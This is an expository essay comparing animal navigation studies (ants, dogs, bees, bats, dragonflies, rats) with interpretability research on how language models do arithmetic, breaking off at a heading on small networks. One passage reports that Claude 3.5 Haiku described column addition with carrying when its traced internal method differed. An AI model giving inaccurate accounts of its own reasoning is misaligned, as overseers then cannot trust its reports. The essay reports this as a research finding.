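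Research on fruit flies also makes true vector addition more plausible in an insect. In the fly's central complex, a brain region involved in navigation, a row of cells can represent a vector as a wave of activity. The height of the wave stands for the vector's length and the position of its peak for the direction. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which maps the region's wiring, explains why this is convenient. Adding two such waves, cell by cell, gives a third wave that represents the sum of the two vectors:

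a cos(θ − α) + b cos(θ − β) = c cos(θ − γ)

Here c and γ are the length and direction of the combined vector. According to *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*, one group of fly neurons effectively sums four vectors in this way to track the fly's direction of travel. This means an insect brain can add vectors, though the fly's sum isn't the ant's home vector. The ant does make errors, and their exact source is still unresolved.

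Some navigation errors may help the animal. *Egocentric Path Integration Models and their Application to Desert Arthropods* points out that if an ant underestimates the distance home, it stops short of the nest, on ground it crossed on the way out and may recognize.

### Ants on stilts

The sky gives an ant its direction but not the distance it has walked. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) tested whether ants use a kind of step counter to measure that distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder and caught them there. They lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and cut other ants' legs short. They then released the ants in a longer channel and recorded where the ants began searching for the nest.

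If an ant measures distance by its steps, it should take about as many steps home as it took on the way out. An ant whose legs are lengthened before the walk home should therefore go past the nest, and one whose legs are shortened should stop before reaching it. Ants did this when tested, and, as also predicted, the error disappeared on later trips, when they walked both ways on their altered legs.

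| Legs | Search began, legs changed at the feeder | Search began, same altered legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Cut to mid-shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The result counts against the idea that ants time their journey. Stilts tended to slow them down, so an ant that walked home for a fixed time would have stopped short. The result does not show that ants count their steps, however. High-speed film indicated that the stilts should have lengthened the homeward run by about 32 per cent, but the ants overshot by 50 per cent. Ants on stilts took about 1,066 steps before searching, normal ants 924 and ants on the shortest legs 727. If they only counted steps, all three groups would have started searching after the same number. Ants may add up some signal from their moving legs, perhaps with a small contribution from the sight of the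 ground passing beneath them.

An ant can use information about distance and direction only when it gets both at the same time. In another experiment, ants walked through a Z-shaped channel whose 4-metre middle section ran at right angles to the rest. When they could see the sky throughout, they headed home at close to the correct angle of 45 degrees from north. When a cover hid the sky over the middle section, they headed only 10 to 15 degrees from north, as though they had hardly walked that section.

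An observer who credits the ant with a home vector is largely right. The ant combines distances and directions into an internal estimate of the way home, though it measures distance crudely and may not add exactly. It also needs other cues to find the nest. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* describes how an ant near its nest relies on visual cues, and finally on a plume of carbon dioxide from the entrance.

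### A dog that seemed to do calculus

Tim Pennings, a mathematician at Hope College, used to throw a tennis ball into Lake Michigan for his corgi, Elvis. The dog ran part of the way along the beach, then jumped in and swam diagonally to the ball. *Do Dogs Know Calculus?* (Pennings, 2003) compares Elvis's routes with the fastest possible ones.

Let the ball be x metres from the shore, and let the dog start z metres along the beach from the point opposite it. If he runs at speed r, enters the water y metres before that point and swims at speed s, the trip takes

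T(y) = (z − y)/r + √(x² + y²)/s

The time is shortest where a small change in y makes no difference to it, which is where y/√(x² + y²) = s/r. Rearranging gives

y/x = s/√(r² − s²)

The best entry point does not depend on the starting distance z. Pennings timed Elvis and used his three fastest runs and swims, which gave 6.40 metres per second on sand and 0.910 metres per second in water. At those speeds, the formula puts the best entry point at y = 0.144x, so for a ball 12 metres out, Elvis should jump in about 1.7 metres before he is level with it.

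Pennings recorded 35 throws and judged by eye, without a statistical test, that most of them lay close to the predicted line. Added together, his figures give y = 0.169x, and Elvis entered the water earlier than the predicted point on 23 of the 35 throws. The error is small in distance and even smaller in time, as the next table shows for a ball 12 metres out and a dog that starts 15 metres along the beach.

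| Where the dog enters the water | Time to reach the ball |
|---|---|
| At once, swimming all the way | 21.11 s |
| 3 m before the point opposite the ball | 15.47 s |
| 2 m before | 15.40 s |
| 1.7 m before (the optimum) | 15.40 s |
| At the point opposite the ball | 15.53 s |

Any sensible entry point gets Elvis to the ball almost as fast as the best one, so the dog's nearly optimal times are weak evidence of optimization. His entry points are better evidence, because they moved further from the point opposite the ball as the throws got longer. But Pennings left out a couple of throws after which Elvis swam the whole way, the one choice in the table that adds several seconds.

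Pennings did not believe that Elvis does calculus, and suggested that natural selection may favour animals with good judgment of this kind. Perruchet and Gallego (2006) proposed a rule that a dog could follow. Science News' *Calculating Dogs* reports that they worked with a Labrador called Salsa on a lakeside beach near Nîmes, and argued that a dog simply chooses, at each moment, the movement that brings it closer to the ball fastest.

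While the dog is far down the beach, running takes it almost directly towards the ball. As it comes level with the ball, more and more of its speed goes sideways. At y metres from the point opposite, running closes the distance at a speed of ry/√(x² + y²), whereas swimming straight to the ball always closes it at s. The dog should jump in when running no longer closes the distance any faster than swimming would:

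ry/√(x² + y²) = s

This is the same equation as before, so it gives the same entry point, y/x = s/√(r² − s²), for every throw and every pair of speeds. An observer therefore can't distinguish the two procedures by watching throws from the water's edge, however many there are. With the local rule, the dog doesn't need to compare whole routes, but he does need to judge how fast he is approaching the ball and know roughly how fast he swims.

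The two procedures give different routes if the dog starts in the water. When Pennings stood 10 to 12 feet from shore with Elvis beside him and threw a stick parallel to the beach, Elvis swam to the shore, ran along it and swam out again. A dog following the local rule would never do this, because swimming to shore brings him no closer to the stick at first. Pennings took this as evidence that Elvis chooses a whole route at the start.

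He and Roland Minton then measured where Elvis switches from one route to the other, as *Optimal Fetching* (2007) reports. For a dog and a ball that are both x metres out, the detour by land becomes faster once the ball is more than

2x√((r + s)/(r − s))

metres away. Elvis ran at a leisurely 3.02 metres per second that afternoon and swam at 0.73, so with x at 4 metres he should have switched at 10.24 metres. Over nine throws, he swam directly to the nearer balls and took the detour for the farther ones, but he switched somewhere between 14 and 15 metres. At 14 metres, by the same formulae, the direct swim takes about 19 seconds and the detour about 15. Minton and Pennings concluded that Elvis "knows bifurcations qualitatively, but not quantitatively".

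Nine throws to one dog can't establish much, but they fit neither exact optimization nor the local rule alone. Elvis might head for the beach whenever the ball looks far away, and use the local rule once he gets there. He might also dislike the extra effort of getting in and out of the water, in which case he wasn't trying to take the quickest route.

### Morgan's canon

Perruchet and Gallego considered their rule more plausible because it assumes less about what a dog knows. Psychologists have a traditional principle for such choices, known as Morgan's canon. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it.

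Morgan's terrier Tony could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn the trick by accident and slowly get better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have supposed that Tony understood latches. Morgan therefore had evidence for the simpler explanation, that Tony had learned by trial and error, and didn't have to rely on its simplicity alone.

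Morgan's canon guards against over-attribution but not under-attribution. If an animal does use a map, an observer who always prefers explanations that use lower faculties will deny it as long as anyone can devise one. Morgan himself accepted that simplicity does not guarantee truth, and he later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when independent evidence shows that the animal has the higher faculty.

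It is also hard to say which explanation is simpler. A single map can explain many kinds of journey, whereas an account without one may need a compass, a distance record, a store of remembered views and a rule for combining them. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008) that researchers should follow the evidence and suspend judgment where it doesn't favour either account. Starting the dog in the water was useful because the local rule and the whole-route account predict different behaviour there.

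### Do bees have maps?

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 for an internal representation of places and their relative positions. An animal with such a map should be able to take a direct route it has never used between two places it knows. For decades, researchers treated such shortcuts as the best evidence of a map.

In 1986 James Gould concluded that honeybees have maps. He trained bees to fly from their hive to a feeder, caught them as they set out, carried them in the dark to a different place and released them. They could not see the feeder from there, but they flew towards it instead of following the compass course they would have taken from the hive.

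Fred Dyer ran a similar experiment in 1991 but released the bees on lower ground, where they could not see the landscape around the feeder. These bees flew in the compass direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder, which was wrong from the new site. So Gould's bees may have recognized distant landmarks that they normally saw on the way to the feeder. That would explain how they succeeded without a map, since a bee can steer by a familiar hill without knowing where it is in relation to anything else.

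In 2014 Cheeseman and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation, that bees find home by attaching compass directions, read from the sun, to the places they recognize. They anaesthetized bees for several hours, which delayed their internal clocks. Because the sun moves across the sky, a bee whose clock is behind misreads direction. They released the bees at an unexpected place and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the wrong direction, as expected from their delayed clocks, but then corrected course and got home about as well as untreated bees. The paper's title says this "proves bees use a cognitive map".

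Cheung and colleagues replied that there was still no convincing evidence that bees use a map. A bee that has finished its mistaken flight can look at the skyline and move so that the skyline matches views it remembers, which requires neither the sun nor a map. Cheeseman's team answered that a map remained the best interpretation. The experiment undermines the explanation based on the sun, but it leaves other possible explanations besides a map.

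An ant can compare what it sees with stored views as it turns, and go in the direction where the match is best. This can work even at a spot the ant has never visited, because a distant skyline changes little over a short distance.

Even taking a shortcut is no longer clear evidence of a map. Voegeli and colleagues trained desert ants to visit two feeders, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest, through separate channels set 45 degrees apart. The channel walls hid every landmark. The researchers then removed the food from the first feeder and opened a new channel that led towards the second. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the side where the second feeder had been, and their searches spread in that direction. Seventeen ants that knew only the first feeder searched evenly on both sides.

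An ant can travel between two feeders using path integration alone. It remembers the vector from the nest to each feeder and keeps track of its own current vector from the nest. To reach the second feeder from the first, it only has to walk until its current vector matches the one it remembers for the second. It doesn't need to store where the feeders are relative to each other, because that follows from their positions relative to the nest.

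Voegeli and colleagues suggest a stricter test. Experimenters would take an ant or bee from its nest before it sets out and put it down at a familiar feeding site, so that it had no useful record of the journey. If it recognized the place and went directly to another feeding site, it would have to know how the two sites are related. Preliminary trials with desert ants were negative, and nobody has done the experiment under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* likewise treats insect maps as an open question and suggests that discovering the neural mechanisms could settle it.

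### The evidence from bats

The case for maps is stronger in bats. In 2020 Toledo, Shohami and colleagues published tracks of 172 wild Egyptian fruit bats, recorded over four years in northern Israel, where they had also mapped the fruit trees. The bats rarely searched at random. They made long, straight flights to particular trees, often taking shortcuts. The researchers used simulations and experiments with displaced bats to argue against explanations that do not involve a map.

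A shortcut is informative only if the animal has not flown it before, and an observer usually doesn't know where a wild animal has been. Harten, Katz and colleagues, also in 2020, solved this problem by tracking young fruit bats from their first flight outdoors. The bats took routes that were new to them, so they were not repeating old ones, but a bat could in principle manage some shortcuts by path integration, as the ants did. Path integration is a harder explanation to defend for the experiments in which people carried bats to another place, because those bats had not flown the route themselves.

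Fruit bats have good eyesight and may steer by distant hills or lights. Goldshtein and colleagues (2024) therefore studied a small insect-eating species, Kuhl's pipistrelle. They moved bats up to about 3 kilometres from their roost and covered the eyes of some of them. Those bats still found their way back using echolocation, although echoes reveal objects only within a few tens of metres. Since they couldn't perceive anything near home from that far away, they must have recognized where they were from nearby echoes and known which way to go from there.

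This rules out most simple explanations offered for bees, but a sceptic could still suppose that the bat remembers the direction home from each place it recognizes. A list of these directions would help with only one destination. The fruit bats flew directly to many different trees, so they would need a separate list for each tree, and a large enough collection of lists would contain much of the information in a map.

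In 2025 Palgi and colleagues recorded from neurons of fruit bats flying outdoors on a small island off Tanzania. Some of the neurons fire when the bat's head points in a particular direction, and that direction stayed the same all over the island. The bats therefore have an internal compass that stays stable over natural distances. An animal that navigates by a map needs a compass, but so does an ant that has no map, so this finding doesn't show whether the bats use a map. The behaviour of the displaced bats remains the better evidence for one.

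### Dragonflies that anticipate their prey

A dragonfly catches flying insects in less than a second. Researchers long thought that it did so reactively, turning whenever the direction to the prey began to change in order to keep that direction constant. Sailors use the same cue to recognize a collision course. Like a fielder who cancels optical acceleration, the dragonfly would not need to predict anything.

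Mischiati and colleagues tested whether dragonflies only react to their prey's movements in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering* (2015). They attached tiny reflective markers to dragonflies and tracked the head and body separately as the insects chased prey, including an artificial target that the researchers controlled. If the dragonflies were only reacting, each turn should have followed a change in the direction to the prey, after a delay for vision and muscles.

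Many turns did not fit this pattern. The dragonflies rotated their bodies to line up with the prey's flight path, even when the direction to the prey did not require a turn. These turns would have swept the prey's image across the eye, but the head moved at almost the same instant to keep the image in place. Vision is too slow to guide such a quick correction, so the dragonfly must predict both how its own turn will affect what it sees and how the prey will move if it keeps going as before. When the target changed speed unexpectedly, the correction came later, as expected if the insect had to see the change first.

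The reactive rule had seemed adequate because researchers had mostly looked at the overall flight path, which may be the same whether a dragonfly predicts or reacts. The separate movements of the head revealed that the dragonfly was predicting. The experiment provides evidence that it anticipates the next moments of the chase, but not that it calculates a meeting point at the start and flies there. It still relies on reaction when the prey does something unexpected.

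### A rat that changes its method

Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed in 1996 that a rat can solve the same task in two ways and switch between them. All the studies above treat an animal as though it had only one procedure.

Packard and McGaugh trained rats in a maze shaped like a plus sign. A rat always started in the south arm and found food in the west arm, so it had to turn left. It could learn this as a place ("go to the west arm", which it might recognize from objects in the room) or as a response ("turn left"), and either would lead it to the food. To find out which a rat had learned, Packard and McGaugh started it in the north arm. It would now turn right and go west if it had learned the place, or turn left and go east if it had learned the response.

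After a week of training, most rats went to the place, but after another week, most made the habitual turn. Their success at finding the food in ordinary trials did not reveal the change.

Before each test, Packard and McGaugh also injected some of the rats with an anaesthetic that briefly silenced either the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits. Other rats received salt water for comparison.

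| Injection | Test after one week | Test after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Most went to the place | Most made the habitual turn |
| Hippocampus silenced | No clear preference | Most made the habitual turn |
| Caudate nucleus silenced | Most went to the place | Most went to the place |

The bottom row shows that the rats still remembered the place after two weeks, since they went to the right arm again when the habit was unavailable. In the first week, rats with the hippocampus silenced had no habit strong enough to take over. So the place memory came first, and the habit later took control of the behaviour without erasing the memory. An experimenter who tested in only one of the weeks would conclude that rats learn places if it was the first, or turns if it was the second.

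## How do language models do arithmetic?

Researchers can switch off a single artificial neuron in a language model, or copy its activity from one question to another. These interventions are more precise than Packard and McGaugh's, which could only silence a whole region of a rat's brain for a short time. Several teams have used them to study how language models add and subtract, and their findings seem at first to contradict one another.

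A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. It learns from its training text that "95" should follow "36 + 59 =". Most of the research concerns sums that a model answers at once, without written steps. A model that writes out its steps is a different case because it can refer back to the digits and carries it has already written. When a model runs a program, the program does the addition.

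### The neurons behind 226 − 68

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models learn a general method for arithmetic or memorize the answers. The experiments mainly use Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The model represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce an answer such as 158 in one step.

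To locate the circuit, researchers gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on an unrelated question, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if the swap made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other question's answer, 38, more likely. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the minus sign to the final position. There, blocks of neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer.

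The team then held everything outside this circuit at its average activity. Across the four basic operations, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the network's preference for the correct answer, a faithfulness score of 0.96. This result locates the arithmetic within the network but doesn't explain how the circuit does it.

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the swaps one neuron at a time. About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to produce the right answers. The team plotted when each of these neurons fires and which answers' scores it raises. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It raises the scores of 157 and 168 as much as that of 158. Other neurons fire when, for example, the first number is even or the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular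 number.

No single neuron has to determine the answer if enough neurons promote sets of answers that overlap on the correct one. The next table illustrates this with three rules, only the first of which comes from the study.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
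| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues then sorted the neurons into types, such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They defined the types after looking at the plots, and a program assigned a neuron to a type if the inputs that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the inputs that type should cover. The program labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

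Finally, they tested the labels by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions to which its rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other questions. Accuracy fell no further because other rules still favoured the right answer and because some neurons had failed to fire for questions they should have covered. Removing the neurons whose rules fitted a particular question lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models they studied, removing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

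The researchers had expected the model to make mistakes where too few rules applied, but the questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. On the questions it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose contributions add up to an answer, rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. The ablations are good evidence that these neurons produce the answers and that the labels are at least partly accurate. It is less certain that the labels describe the method the models use. The researchers warn that they defined the types by patterns that people can recognize, and a neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 may belong to a larger regularity that its label leaves out.

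### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a regularity. They studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They first examined how the models represent numbers. As a number increases from 0 to 99, the model's internal activity moves steadily along a line and also goes round four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the pattern a generalized helix.

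Each circle works like a dial. To add two numbers, the model can turn each dial by the angle for the first number and then by the angle for the second. This is how it would work for 36 + 59:

| Dial completes a turn every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
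| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The position along the line is then enough to choose between 95 and 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from research on small networks that add the way a clock does. To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activity for one of the numbers with values from their formula. This restored the right answer almost as well as the original activity. Removing the helix hurt performance about as much as removing everything the model represented about the number. They also found that attention heads bring the two helices together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer.

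This account does not establish how the model combines two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that computation. They allow that the Clock may be one method among several. Their evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98 per cent of the sums right, than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which got about 80 and 77 per cent. Their formulae also describe much, but not all, of what GPT-J's most important neurons do. When they replaced those neurons' activity with values from the formulae, the model performed only about 75 per cent as well as with the real activity.

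### Claude's addition and Claude's explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit exactly. The researchers had considered two more obvious possibilities, a huge memorized table of sums and the longhand method taught in school, but found neither.

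One path produces an estimate of roughly 92 for the sum. The other uses the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5, from what is effectively a memorized table of one-digit sums. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The method never has to carry a one because the estimate already covers the tens.

The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside explicit arithmetic problems. The researchers found it active in columns of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model has to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When they replaced the entry with the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorized list of whole sums could not explain these results.

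However, researchers identified the two paths indirectly. *Circuit Tracing* explains that they trace a "replacement model", in which parts that are easier to interpret replace the blocks of neurons they imitate. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is column addition, which doesn't match the traced paths. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such guidance. If so, the model picked up this over-attribution from its training text. The tracing may have missed a carry, so the mismatch isn't certain. But Claude would probably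 have given the same explanation whatever method it used, so the explanation is almost no evidence of how it did the sum.

### One mechanism at different grains

The findings of two of these studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues say that GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B have no algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the same two models have one for addition. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that favours every answer ending in 5 as a heuristic. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, that neuron reads one position of the dial that completes a turn every 10. A neuron that favours a range of answers could be reading the line or a slow dial.

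*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarizes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that language models use slowly repeating patterns to approximate the size of an answer and quickly repeating ones to work out remainders. Claude's two paths, one for an estimate and one for the last digit, are a coarse version of this.

The best evidence that neurons and dials belong to one mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so it was natural to suppose that the model would count six places round it instead.

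Feucht and colleagues tested how a language model adds months by moving activity between questions. When they took the activity that represents the answer to 6 + 8 and inserted it into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. When they inserted activity from a question about August into a plain sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. A probe can find a circle of months in the model, but the model doesn't use that circle to add, so an observer who inferred the procedure from the shape would be wrong.

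In the same experiment, the model often failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When the researchers moved its activity from these failed questions into a plain sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. It had often done the addition correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

Most of the adding in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, which the model uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums alike. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86. The 28 fall into groups, each of which repeats at its own interval, and the combined output of a group points to the right position on the matching dial. Two of the neurons, for instance, deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed that pair,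 the model's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

Each of these neurons looks like a narrow rule, but they work together to turn dials. The study closely examines only one layer of one model, and other layers also contribute, so it doesn't show that every neuron in the bag belongs to such a group.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, divided the work by digit instead. They looked for neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds, then transferred one group's activity from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units neurons handle only the units, transferring their activity from the second sum to the first should change the model's answer from 578 to 573.

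Llama 3 8B gave the predicted mixture in 51 per cent of trials for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The 70B version did so in 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of structured processing and not merely heuristics. But the sums had no carries, so the digits in one column didn't affect those in another, and the main experiment gives little evidence about how the models handle carrying, the hardest part of column addition.

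The larger Llama is also the largest model in which Nikankin and colleagues reported results similar to those in Llama3-8B. The 2026 studies of these neurons and dials used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they don't settle how models much larger than that do addition.

### Symbols, words and code

If the neurons do arithmetic, the same ones should be active however a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models by writing each problem as a bare calculation, a story and a line of Python code. The models had to predict the code's result without running it. Scores on the same 2,520 multiplications differed greatly across the three formats.

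| Model | Symbols | Word problems | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

The smallest model gets almost three quarters of the products right when they appear in code. A tester who presented the same products only in symbols would conclude that it can hardly multiply, which would be under-attribution.

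Naganna and colleagues found that a small set of neurons ranks among the most important in all three formats. They then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not as bare symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Results for division were less consistent. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

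The researchers conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from different formats using separate circuits. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem. A probe can read the answer from the network's activity by layer 19, and many of the copied neurons are in later layers, so the transfer may have delivered an answer already computed in the successful attempt. The repair does show that the later stages can use the same signals whatever the format.

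The shared neurons also don't always keep the same types across formats. Using the types from the 2024 study, Naganna and colleagues found that only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats. The average for the four operations was 31 per cent. A neuron can have several types, so its types in different formats usually overlapped even when they didn't match exactly. But the evidence that the same neurons take part in each format is stronger than the evidence that each neuron follows a fixed rule that people can name.

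### Is a large enough bag of heuristics an algorithm?

The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes the heuristics hypothesis, that everything a neural network does comes from combining heuristics, or simple functions that people can understand, such as lookups and logical tests. On this view, networks handle new cases by combining their heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Even a network that searches or plans would do so using heuristics.

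The case for this view is that every algorithm consists of simple steps. A pocket calculator adds using logic gates, each of which follows a trivial rule, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. A list of these rules wouldn't show that the calculator adds, because addition depends on how the gates are connected. So the narrow roles of individual neurons in Llama3-8B don't prove that the model has no algorithm.

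The essay concedes that anything can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, so some versions of the hypothesis rule nothing out. It also notes that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which biases the evidence towards simple rules.

The usual reply comes from the theory of computation, where a general algorithm must have one finite description that works for inputs of every size. Column addition can be described in a few lines, which apply to numbers with three digits or three thousand digits. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result in the millions, so a set of such rules has to grow to cover larger numbers. A calculator has a limited display too, but it repeats the same small unit for every digit, and an engineer could extend it by adding more units.

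Single-token sums can't show which view is right, because there are only about a million pairs of numbers up to 1,000 and a large enough set of rules for particular ranges could cover them all. Longer numbers, which a model has to read and write in several tokens, can help distinguish the two views. If the model depends on such rules, its accuracy should collapse on numbers longer than those common in training, whereas if it carries out a general algorithm perfectly, length should make no difference.

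A general method with occasional slips would fall in between. If a model got each digit right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get 90 per cent of ten-digit answers right but only 37 per cent of hundred-digit ones. The kinds of mistakes it made would then be better evidence of its method than its score.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied addition errors in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, by giving it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into a digit before it has written any of the digits to the right, where the carry comes from. Column addition avoids this problem by starting on the right.

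Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

carry potential = (total of the next column)/10 + (total of the column after that)/100 + …

The correct carry is the whole-number part of the potential. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and ones columns total 14 and 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in estimating the potential would not change the carry. But in 133 + 433 + 233 = 799, both columns total 9 and the potential is 0.99. An estimate that is slightly too high produces a carry of 1, and the answer starts with 8 instead of 7.

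The model's mistakes followed this pattern. Its wrong digits were typically off by one and clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. Its internal activity also shifted gradually as the potential rose. The researchers could read both the column total and the potential from that activity, and corrected many wrong digits by checking one against the other.

Qwen3-4B seems to have a general but imprecise method of addition, at least for numbers of this length. One short formula predicts where the errors fall, and Wen and colleagues found similar patterns at the other positions inside the number, which would be unlikely if the model used a loose collection of rules for particular ranges. The errors also rule out column addition, which computes each carry exactly. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the method would work at a hundred digits, and they suspect that the estimate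 gets noisier as the text gets longer.

Neural networks can learn systematic arithmetic when their training requires it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add numbers of a set length and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on multiplication represents the carry explicitly if the digits are in a suitable format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings on large language models, whose training text never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

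## Which algorithms do small, fully analysed networks learn?

A language model uses the same components for many tasks, which makes it hard to account for everything it does to compute a single sum. A small network trained on one mathematical task is easier to study, because researchers can test it on every possible input and examine all its weights. Even so, researchers have had to revise several of the best-known accounts of which algorithms these networks use.

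### Grokking

The most studied task is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

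The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those untrained questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

The change inside the network was more gradual. It began to build a general method after about 1,400 passes, long before its test results improved. Nanda and colleagues detected this by removing the general method's signals from the network's outputs. As training continued, the removal damaged its answers to the training questions more and more, so it was relying less on memory. The memorized answers faded last, because the training procedure penalized large weights and the general method worked with smaller ones. As with Packard and McGaugh's rats, success on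 familiar questions did not reveal the change of method.

### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds by turning dials, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark later described in language models. This suits modular addition, because a dial also starts again after a full turn. Each dial is a circle on which the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. The network uses trigonometric identities to find the sine and cosine of the combined angle, w(a + b), and then gives each possible answer c a score:

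score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. On a single circle the margin is tiny, since the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998. But the network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 is next to the correct one on the k = 14 circle, but its average score over all five is only 0.28.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. When they replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from their formulae, its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the network's performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it.

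### The clock and the pizza

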